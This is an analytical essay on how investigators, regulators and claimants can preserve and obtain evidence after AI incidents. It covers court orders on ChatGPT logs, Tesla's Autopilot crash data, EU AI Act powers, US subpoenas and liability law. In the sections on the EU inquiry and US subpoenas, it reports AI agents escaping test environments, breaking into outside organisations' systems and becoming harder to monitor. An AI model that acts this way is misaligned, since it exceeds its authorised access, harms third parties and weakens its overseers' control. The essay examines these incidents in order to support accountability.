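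On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if users had requested the deletion or privacy laws might require it. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and many business customers who used OpenAI's models through their own software. OpenAI said the order did not cover ChatGPT's enterprise and education versions or customers with no-retention agreements.

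OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. They had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and some had deleted those conversations. But if OpenAI had kept deleting logs, the publishers could never have checked what was in them. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

The parties later agreed to end the order, and Wang approved their agreement on 9 October 2025. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted conversations had ended on 26 September. The company still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving conversations from accounts the publishers had identified. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations after removing identifying details, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

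A sample of conversations can help show how often ChatGPT reproduced articles, but it would be almost useless for investigating one incident, because it would probably not include the relevant conversation. Investigators can usually start from a known account, system and period. If an agent made an unauthorised payment on 3 March, its operator can keep that agent's records for the preceding weeks and let other records expire. If nobody yet knows when the fault began or whom it affected, the preservation order has to be wider, and regular reviews could narrow it as investigators learn more.

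### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 in Florida, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver assistance on when he bent down to find his phone. The car ran through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. To judge whether Autopilot had contributed, investigators needed to know what the car had detected and how it had responded.

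Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025) cites an account of the trial evidence by Fred Lambert of Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site. According to Lambert, within about three minutes of the crash the car had sent Tesla a file containing video and Autopilot data, then deleted its own copy. When a police investigator asked Tesla for data, a company lawyer told him he did not need a subpoena and advised him how to word his request. Tesla sent him records from the car's entertainment system, but not the Autopilot file. A Tesla technician later examined the Autopilot computer and said its data was corrupted.

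Tesla said for years that it did not have the file. In 2024 the claimants' experts copied the memory of the Autopilot computer and recovered the data. Deleting a file often removes only the entry that records its location, so the contents can survive until something overwrites them. The experts also found a record of the file reaching Tesla's servers. Tesla then acknowledged receiving it. Its lawyers blamed a mistake and denied any intention to hide the file.

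In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages against it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court in July 2026 to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages. Their arguments concerned the size of the award and its effect on innovation.

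The recovery depended partly on luck, because the computer had survived and nothing had overwritten the file. It also depended on someone other than Tesla having the computer. If the data had existed only on a cloud server, the claimants would have had no device to copy. In such cases, a company's statement that it has no data should be checked against upload records, backups and deletion logs.

### Automatic duties and orders that someone must seek

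A duty to preserve records that begins automatically can protect them before anyone outside the company knows they exist. In American civil litigation, a party has to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, even if no court has ordered it to. Under Rule 37(e) of the federal civil procedure rules, a court can act if a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep electronic records and nobody can restore or replace them. The most severe penalties, such as telling the jury to presume the records were unfavourable, require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of them. A company that lost its logs through carelessness therefore faces milder consequences than one that destroyed them deliberately to keep them from its opponent, even though investigators lose the same evidence in both cases.

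AI reporting laws do little to ensure that evidence is preserved. LaRoche (2026) observes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the laws in California, New York and Illinois do not specify what evidence developers must keep. Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act will apply automatically, but it restricts changes to a system without requiring anyone to copy its logs.

A court can order specific companies to preserve specific records from a set period, and can punish a company that disobeys. But someone has to know enough to request the order. The publishers suing OpenAI obtained theirs more than 16 months after the *Times* sued, and it could not recover conversations that OpenAI had already deleted. A rejected job applicant has a much harder task, since she may not know which company supplied the software, and the relevant logs may be kept for only six months.

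A better rule would combine the two. Any reportable incident, or a credible complaint of serious harm, would automatically require every company in the chain to stop deleting the affected system's records for perhaps 90 days. An authority or court could then extend the duty for the records that matter and let companies delete the rest. Companies would need some extra storage and would keep some personal data longer than usual, but this would affect far fewer people than the ChatGPT order did.

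### Signs that preservation failed

An auditor who arrives months after an incident has to judge whether the surviving records are complete. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* reports CISA's warning that logs can be useless in a real incident if they arrive too late, lack key details or have unreliable timestamps. The table lists some possible warning signs for AI systems.

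| Sign | What may have happened | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| No log entries around the time of the incident | Logging failed, or someone deleted entries | Records from other systems, such as a bank or mail server |
| The model's version is missing, or appears only as "latest" | The company updated the model before recording which one it used | The supplier's update history and the company's software archive |
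| Staff exported the logs weeks after the incident | Automatic deletion had already removed some, or someone edited them | The deletion schedule and the date of the instruction to preserve |
| The earliest hash is much later than the copy | Someone may have changed the copy in between | Other copies, and everyone who had access |
| The company supplies summaries instead of original entries | It discarded the details or chose what to include | The original files and the program that produced the summaries |
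| A record shows that a file arrived, but the company cannot find it | Someone deleted or overlooked it | Backups, server records and the device that sent it |

None of these signs proves misconduct. Suppose a system writes 12 log entries an hour at random times. The chance that a particular 40-minute period contains no entries is e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000. But the system writes about 105,000 entries a year, so gaps of at least 40 minutes would occur by chance about 35 times a year. One such gap somewhere in a year of logs is therefore very weak evidence, but a gap that covers the incident needs an explanation. Real systems are also quieter at night, so the auditor should compare the gap with the same hours on other days.

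## What regulators can compel a company to hand over

An auditor can check a log for gaps only if the company hands it over, and a company that fears the result may refuse. Several authorities can compel the company to cooperate, but most can act only to enforce a particular law, so what they can obtain after an incident depends on which law covers the system.

| Authority | What it can demand | When it may ask | Sanction for refusing or misleading it | Usable from |
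|---|---|---|---|---|
| National market surveillance authorities (AI Act, Article 74) | Documentation, data and logs; source code as a last resort | To check a high-risk system against the Act | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking the high-risk duties; up to €7.5 million or 1% for false or incomplete answers | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Equality bodies and similar authorities (AI Act, Article 77) | Documents written under the Act | When their own legal task requires it | As above | December 2027 |
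| European Commission (AI Act, Articles 91 and 92) | Information about a general-purpose model, and access to the model | To check compliance or investigate a systemic risk | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | August 2026 |
| EU data protection authorities | Information, personal data and entry to premises | To investigate the use of personal data | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | May 2018 |
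| US state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission | Documents, written answers and testimony | To investigate a possible breach of the laws they enforce | A court order, then penalties for contempt | Now |
| US road-safety regulator (NHTSA) | Crash reports, records and inspection of vehicles | After any crash that meets set criteria | More than $27,000 a day for each violation | June 2021 |
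| UK automated-vehicle inspectors | Entry to premises, evidence and answers | After an incident involving a self-driving vehicle | Criminal prosecution | Planned for 2027 |

### High-risk systems in the EU

In the invented case of the rejected job applicant, the regulator that opened an inquiry in September 2028 would be a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Article 74 entitles it to full access to the developer's documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as its task requires. Under Article 21 it can also demand any logs the developer controls. An older EU regulation on product checks, which the Act extends to AI, lets it inspect premises unannounced, obtain a copy of the product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it.

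The authority can demand source code only as a last resort. It must explain why it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and it must first have exhausted the tests it could run with the data and documentation, or found them insufficient. If the missing information concerns another company's general-purpose model inside the product, the authority can ask the Commission's AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

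All these powers are for establishing whether a system complies with the Act. An authority could prove that the developer's documentation was inadequate, impose a fine and close the case without learning why the software rejected this applicant.

Article 77 of the EU AI Act, as enacted in 2024, lets bodies that protect fundamental rights demand any documentation the Act requires for the uses listed in Annex III. An equality body could use this power to investigate whether hiring software disadvantages women. If the documents do not settle the matter, it can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that these bodies request documents through the market surveillance authority instead of directly from companies. That would spare companies duplicate requests, but an equality body's investigation would depend on how quickly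 the authority acts.

Neither article is much use before the high-risk duties begin, because until then developers do not have to write the documents or keep the logs. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, data protection authorities can already order a company to provide information, audit its use of personal data and enter its premises. These powers cover most software that scores borrowers or job applicants, but not an AI agent that breaks into a server holding no personal data. An order also has to be enforced, and the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling in CK's favour.

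### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The Commission supervises general-purpose models itself, through the AI Office. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Before that date, it could ask developers for information but could not fine them for refusing.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that developers must keep, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline. A company can be fined for not answering, or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

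Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may do this if the information it received was insufficient to assess compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. The second ground is more useful after an incident, because the Commission doesn't first have to find that information insufficient. Its scientific panel of outside experts can prompt an investigation by issuing an alert, which needs a simple majority of the panel, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

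Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with it. Access can include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and the company must remove technical obstacles that would materially impede the evaluation. But the request must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a company could object to a demand for weights if the Commission only wanted to count how often a model gives a certain answer.

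The Commission can use these powers before it opens formal proceedings, the stage that may end in a fine. If it finds an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can also order interim measures before proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market. The company gets at least 21 days to respond in writing to preliminary findings. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the decision rested on incomplete or misleading information. It has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, although an investigative step restarts that period.

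These rules mainly cover access to a model and include little about the records of a single incident. Article 91 is broad enough for the Commission to request an agent's transcripts if they bear on compliance. But the Commission cannot obtain transcripts that the developer has deleted, and evaluating the model, if it still exists, may not reproduce what the agent did during the incident.

### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

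The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission wrote to some developers of the most advanced models, without naming them. It asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

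These were general questions, sent a few weeks after several companies had disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. On 9 October, *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported that the European Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about such attacks. The same day, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on incidents in which developers lost control of models. The inquiry concerns the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and separate tests in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient.

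The Commission later asked for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January. The Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, a spokesperson told Bloomberg (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not yet opened a formal investigation, although some reports have called the inquiry one. It had used only requests under Article 91, the milder of its two ways of obtaining evidence.

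The main legal obstacle is the AI Act's research exemption, which excludes research, testing or development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. OpenAI's technical report, described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, makes the question harder because it names a research model used only inside the company as the main driver of the attack. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved. The exemption would protect OpenAI less for any model it had already released.

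The Commission could reply in at least two ways. It could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, an option that people familiar with the matter described to Bloomberg. Under this view, a developer that sells powerful models has to assess its risks throughout, and an escape shows that it did so badly. The Commission could also argue that the exemption does not apply, because it excludes testing in real-world conditions and OpenAI's agents reached another company's live servers. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and OpenAI could argue that an escape from a closed test does not fit that definition. The first reply looks stronger because it does not require the Commission to stretch the definition.

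Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, maintains that existing legislation can address rogue systems, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). If a court disagreed, the Commission would also lose much of its power to demand records about such incidents, because it can require information only to assess compliance with duties that apply. Both companies have answered voluntarily so far, so no court has tested whether the Commission could have forced them to.

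### Subpoenas, civil demands and pledges in the United States

American authorities rely mostly on general consumer-protection powers. In most states, the attorney general can demand documents and testimony before filing a lawsuit. In August 2026 Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face incident, and attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve internal documents, Axios reported. The subpoena is stronger than a request to preserve documents because Alabama's attorney general could ask a judge to enforce it if OpenAI refused. OpenAI could ask the judge to narrow the subpoena or set it aside, for instance by arguing that the incident had too little to do with Alabama.

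The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices nationwide, has a similar tool called a civil investigative demand, which can require documents, written answers, reports and sworn testimony. A company can petition the agency to limit or withdraw the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the company can be held in contempt only if it disobeys the court's order. In July 2023 *The Washington Post* published a 20-page demand the FTC sent to OpenAI. The questions covered how the company trained its models, what complaints it had received about false statements, and a bug that had exposed some users' data. The FTC normally keeps such inquiries confidential, so the public may never learn that one took place.

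To use this power after an incident, the FTC needs a theory of how the company may have treated people unfairly or deceived them. That is straightforward if a lender's software charged some customers more than the lender advertised, but harder if an agent attacked another company's servers and no consumer lost anything. Even then, the FTC could argue that the company had misled customers about its safeguards. Federal prosecutors have an even harder task under the main computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Fischer and Presta point out that the law requires proof of intentional access without authorisation, and that when an AI system acts by itself, there may be no clearly responsible party.

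State laws on frontier models add little to these investigative powers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but it does not give the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, a right to inspect a model, read transcripts or question staff. It does not require outside audits, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 would have required one every year. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, up to $1 million per violation, and would have to use general subpoena powers to obtain the evidence. Like the laws in New York and Illinois, SB 53 does not specify what evidence a developer must keep.

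The White House has tried persuasion instead. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, committing to four layers of controls and audits, as Fischer and Presta report. Such a pledge can lead to audits that no statute requires, and a company that has announced an audit will find it awkward to back out. But the pledge does not entitle officials to demand transcripts, and breaking it carries no fine. The FTC might treat a broken public promise as deception, as it has often done with promises about privacy, but it would have to show that the promise was specific enough to break and that it mattered to customers.

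### Vehicle law as a comparison

Investigators of self-driving cars have more specific powers. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered named manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which automated driving was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. Since an amendment in June 2025, companies have had five days to report a crash in which, for example, someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the car hit a pedestrian. They report less serious crashes of driverless systems monthly.

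This duty arises without anyone having to suspect wrongdoing or decide whether the software was at fault, because it depends on observable facts such as whether an airbag deployed. California's test for deceptive AI models, by contrast, depends on whether an event demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which a developer may not know until long after the deadline.

After receiving a report, NHTSA can demand records and sworn answers, inspect the vehicle and impound it for up to 72 hours. The total penalty for a related series of violations can reach about $139 million. Cruise filed an incomplete report despite these powers.

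The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving authorised self-driving vehicles in order to reduce future risks, not to establish blame. AI law has no equivalent. The inspectors can enter premises, take evidence and require people to answer questions, and obstructing them is an offence. A separate part of the Act makes it a crime for a company behind a self-driving vehicle to withhold safety information or give false safety information, with heavier penalties if this leads to death or serious injury. The government planned to bring the scheme into operation in the second half of 2027, so the inspectors are still untested.

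Separating the investigation of causes from enforcement can help investigators find those causes. An engineer may speak more freely to an inspector who wants to know why the car failed than to a regulator who can withdraw the company's licence. The inquiry can also continue after the regulator has proved a breach or found none.

The UK has no equivalent for other AI systems. Its data protection regulator can demand information and inspect how an organisation uses personal data. A 2025 law also lets the regulator interview staff and require a company to commission a report from an approved expert. A company that defies the regulator risks a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. These powers would cover a credit-scoring firm, but they leave out many incidents in which an AI agent damages a system without misusing personal data.

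Vehicle rules would be easier to apply to AI agents than to systems that cause harm gradually. A crash has a time, a place and a damaged car that an inspector can impound, but gradual bias like the hospital algorithm's has no single event to trigger an inspection. If an agent gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system, that would be such an event, and a law could give an inspector the right to the agent's transcripts whether or not anybody suspected a breach of the rules.

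### Trade secrets and security

Companies often object that inspection would expose their trade secrets. Söderlund explains that the EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. This protection can last indefinitely. It can also make even the simplest system opaque, since outsiders cannot examine a short decision tree if its owner keeps it confidential.

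Companies have some reason to worry that competitors will copy an AI system, or applicants will game it, if they see how it works, but giving the material to a regulator bound to confidentiality does not show it to either group. The EU Trade Secrets Directive also permits disclosure to public authorities when EU or national law requires it in the public interest. A company that receives a valid request under the AI Act can therefore insist that the authority keep the answer secret, but it cannot refuse to answer on grounds of secrecy.

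Companies can still slow an inquiry by marking everything confidential. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces the Commission's rules against this, which have been in force since 10 August 2026. The Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify each claim of secrecy, supply a version with the secrets removed and briefly describe every removal. If the company fails to do this, the Commission may assume that the document contains no secrets. The Commission can also disclose confidential material when there is an overriding interest, after giving the company a week to object.

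Companies that file crash reports with NHTSA can ask the agency to withhold certain fields from the public, including the software version and the written account of the crash, but they still have to fill them in.

Security is a more serious objection to handing over a frontier model's weights. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and every additional copy is another target. An authority that questions developers about their defences against theft could hardly justify keeping the weights on an ordinary office server. But it seldom needs its own copy, because evaluators can work on the developer's machines, with staff-level access and under supervision. The Commission must check outside experts' security arrangements before appointing them, and can dismiss experts who let those arrangements lapse.

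When evaluators work on a developer's machines, the developer may be able to see which questions they put to its model and guess what they suspect. The implementing regulation lets the Commission require the developer to switch off logging of the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This protects the inquiry but leaves the developer without a record if it later disputes what the evaluators did. In that case, the Commission should keep its own full log so that a court can check a contested finding.

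### Source code as a last resort

Article 74 treats source code as the most sensitive thing an authority can request. For a traditional credit-scoring program, this makes sense, because the code contains the rule that produces the score. A trained model divides things differently. Its output can be written as

output = f(x; θ)

where x is the input, f is the calculation that the code specifies, and θ stands for the weights, which training has adjusted. Two models can share the same f and behave in opposite ways because their weights differ. An authority that finally obtained the source code of a language model could read how the calculation runs and still have no idea why the model rejected an applicant.

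It is unclear whether Article 74 covers weights. An authority could argue that it must, since the code of a trained model is useless without them. A developer could reply that the Commission's own regulation on general-purpose models lists source code and model weights separately, which suggests they are different things. The authority may be able to avoid the dispute by using its other powers. If it can obtain a copy of the product and test it, it can run the model without reading the code or the weights.

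Source code matters for some faults. If the hiring software misread a date, the error is probably in the program that prepares the CV for the model. Training code can reveal what the developer taught a model to predict, which is what caused the bias in the hospital algorithm. But good documentation should state what the model was trained to predict, and a few test CVs might expose the misread date, so in many cases regulators can reasonably leave the code until later.

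This sequence works less well when it delays access to the version of the model that failed. Suppose the authority spends two months obtaining documents, two more testing on the developer's data and two more disputing whether those tests were sufficient. By then the six months for which companies must keep logs may have passed, and the developer may have replaced the model. A better rule for trained systems would let the authority run the exact version involved from the first day, on the developer's machines if necessary, and require it to exhaust other options only before copying code or weights.

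### Who examines the material

Even complete access achieves little without people who can use it. Before the enforcement powers began, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. If a developer answered a request with 100,000 transcripts that each took ten minutes to read, reading them all would take about 16,700 hours, or more than ten weeks of full-time work for all 40. In practice they would search the files by computer or read a sample, but they would still have to know what to look for, and the developer knows its own systems far better than they do.

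Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, notes criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In November 2026, several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims. They argued that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations, for example about their evaluation results. Uuk reports that they also called on the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

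National authorities may struggle more than the Commission. Söderlund expects their wide range of responsibilities to make enforcement difficult. One authority may have to examine hiring software one month and an exam-grading system the next. Söderlund also warns that some systems will remain technically opaque even after the law has removed the secrecy around them.

Regulators can hire outside experts, but the people who understand frontier models best have often worked for the companies that build them. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it has to consider contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. This reduces the risk of bias but leaves fewer experts to choose from. The Commission can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly. Most of them work in academia and may know less about how a company's internal systems fit together.

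An authority also has to be willing to use its powers. New York City's consumer department seldom used its powers effectively when it enforced the law on hiring tools.

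## What injured people and business customers can obtain

When a regulator does not act, injured people and the companies that bought a faulty system have to look for evidence themselves. An injured person can sue or demand an explanation of a decision. A business customer depends mostly on its contract with the supplier.

### The Product Liability Directive

Product liability law lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends it to software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Software launched earlier stays under a directive from 1985, which has no rules on disclosing evidence.

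Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. They can claim wages lost because of an injury, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses an AI agent causes, and that the directive would not change this. The directive would not help CK with her phone contract or the rejected job applicant either.

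Suppose Marta, who has diabetes, buys an app in March 2027 that uses AI to recommend insulin doses. One night in June, it recommends 14 units instead of her usual 4. She injects them, loses consciousness and breaks her hip. She later learns that the developer had updated the app three days before her injury.

Under Article 9, Marta can obtain the developer's evidence once she sues for compensation. She must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, but she does not have to explain what went wrong inside the app. She has a screenshot of the recommendation, the hospital's measurement of her blood sugar, and a letter from her doctor calling the dose dangerous.

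The court must then require the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. If Marta asked for every user's records since the launch, the judge might allow her only her own log, both versions of the software, the tests of the update and anonymised complaints about similar doses. The judge can restrict who sees trade secrets and can order the developer to present the material in a form Marta can understand, such as a table of readings and recommended doses. The developer can also ask for evidence from Marta, such as the readings stored in her glucose meter.

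| What the developer does | What follows |
|---|---|
| Discloses a log showing that the new version miscalculated the dose | Marta can prove the defect |
| Discloses a log showing that she typed 240 instead of 120 | Her claim is weaker, though she can argue that a safe app would have questioned the reading |
| Withholds the log | The court presumes that the app was defective, unless the developer proves otherwise |
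| Deleted the log before she sued | The directive gives no clear answer |

Even if the developer withholds the log, Marta still has to prove her injury and its connection to the defect. Article 10 makes the connection easier to prove, because a court presumes it if the harm is typical of the defect, and losing consciousness is typical of too much insulin. The developer could try to rebut both presumptions with tests of the app, but a judge may wonder why it did not produce the log. It could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect arrived with its own update or that its terms of use exclude liability.

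The deleted log is a harder problem for Marta, because Article 9 covers evidence at the developer's disposal and does not oblige anyone to keep it. The developer could argue that it has withheld nothing. Marta could rely on another presumption in Article 10, for claimants who face excessive difficulties because of technical complexity, but she would still have to show that a defect was likely. Her screenshot might be enough, but a user without one would be in a much worse position. People have three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is liable, whereas the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months.

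### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims under national law that depend on proving fault. Such claims can cover harms that product liability leaves out, such as discrimination. Potential claimants could have asked the developer of a high-risk system for information to identify who might be liable and what evidence existed (Davis Wright Tremaine, *EU's Proposed AI Liability Directive Sets Procedural Rules*, 2022). The proposal also had rules on preserving evidence. If a company disobeyed an order to disclose, the court would have presumed that it had broken its duty of care, though the company could have rebutted this presumption (EU Law Analysis, 2023).

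The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) used recruitment as an example, and the proposed law might have helped the applicant whose records the employer and the developer deleted on 14 July 2028. A judge was unlikely to rule within eleven days of her complaint. But she could have sent a formal request for evidence instead of an ordinary complaint, and a company that expects a court order has a reason to stop deleting records. The proposal would not have created new grounds for compensation, so better evidence would not have won her compensation if national law gives none for a lost chance of a job.

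To simplify EU law, the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament argued about reviving it in October 2026. Socialists and Greens wanted a new liability law, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. However, the Act regulates companies and gives injured people no right to compensation.

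Van Sparrentak's point about testing concerns a real gap. Hugging Face could not have used the Product Liability Directive against OpenAI, because Hugging Face is a company. A developer can also avoid liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says members of parliament are also concerned that people and European businesses are not fully protected when large companies run harmful experiments.

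### The right to an explanation

People who lose a loan or a job opportunity because of an automated decision still have the right to an explanation under EU data protection law, the same right CK relied on. In her case, the European Court of Justice also held that national law cannot impose a general rule denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

An earlier ruling, on the German credit agency SCHUFA, limits a company's ability to avoid the duty by having an employee sign off on every decision. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* explains that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. If a lender almost always follows the score, the right applies even though a loan officer could overrule it.

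Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions in which a human decision-maker has a larger role. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the deployer must give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure, and significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

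An employer could usefully tell the rejected applicant that the software scored her application 54, below the threshold of 60, that a recruiter agreed with the result, and that having only one recorded year of experience counted most against her. If she has ten years' experience, she might then know that something misread her CV. She would still have no log to prove it, and an employer that had not noticed the error could, in good faith, leave the one-year figure out of its explanation.

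Commentators disagree about how much Article 86 requires. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* reads it as narrower than the data protection right, because the deployer need not explain the logic behind the decision. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the article, argues that an explanation must give people enough information to recognise a breach of the law and complain to a market surveillance authority, for instance by revealing that nobody effectively supervised the system. BEUC's reading fits the purpose of the right better, but the wording of the article favours the narrower one. BEUC also wants a short deadline for any refusal to explain, since Article 86 sets none.

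Even the date Article 86 took effect is uncertain. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones the main rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 but not Article 86, which has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is also postponed, so an employer could argue that no hiring software is legally high-risk yet. A job applicant could reply that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to. Until a court decides, data protection law is the safer basis for a request.

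In *Meister* (2012), a discrimination case, the Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, or on what criteria. But it said a national court could take the employer's refusal to give any information into account when deciding whether to presume discrimination.

### Discovery in American courts

In the United States, the parties to a lawsuit can demand evidence from each other before trial, a process called discovery. Under the federal rules, a claimant can request any material, including emails, training records and test results, that is relevant to the dispute, proportionate to its importance and not legally privileged. Her lawyers can question engineers under oath and subpoena companies outside the lawsuit, such as the supplier of a language model. If a company resists, a judge can order it to comply and penalise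 it if it disobeys. Discovery can therefore show what a company's staff knew, which an explanation under EU law would rarely do.

A claimant usually has to get past a motion to dismiss first. The complaint must state enough facts to make the claim plausible, and the company may hold most of those facts. Derek Mobley, who said that employers using Workday's recruitment software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sued Workday for discrimination in February 2023. A federal judge dismissed his complaint in January 2024 because it lacked the necessary facts, but let him amend it. That July, the judge allowed much of the revised case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. It had taken Mobley 17 months to establish that he could sue the supplier. Many consumers never reach this stage because their contracts require private arbitration, where discovery is usually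 narrower.

European claimants can sometimes use American discovery too. A federal statute, section 1782, lets a US court order a person or company in its district to provide evidence for a foreign case. The claimant can apply before filing that case if they are seriously preparing it. If Marta's app used a language model from a company in San Francisco, she could ask a court there to order the company to provide its records. The judge may refuse, for example if the request is too burdensome.

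Discovery also requires a legal ground for suing. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators from both parties have pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models that people misuse. Such a law could give a hacked company a clearer claim and, through discovery, access to the developer's transcripts.

### The deployer that cannot answer

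Article 86 makes the deployer responsible for explaining a decision, but the supplier may hold the evidence. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) describes companies that log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, the prompt, the documents the service retrieved, the thresholds or the later processing. An employer with only these logs could tell the rejected applicant that the software scored her 54, but not why, or whether the same software would give her the same score today.

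Under data protection law, if the supplier handles personal data on the deployer's behalf, their contract must require the supplier to provide the information needed to show compliance and to allow audits. But the law does not specify which records of an individual decision the supplier must produce, or how quickly. Suppliers often answer audit requests with a certificate or a general security report, which may show that the company had a logging policy when it was assessed but not how its model later handled a particular CV. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* suggests that customers also agree in advance how the two companies will communicate when they have to investigate a problem.

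A good audit clause settles these details before anything goes wrong. The periods in this table are suggestions, and riskier uses may need shorter deadlines and longer retention.

| Term | What the clause could require | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | A serious incident, a credible complaint, a lawsuit or an authority's request is enough | The customer needs the records to find out whether the supplier was at fault, so it cannot prove fault first |
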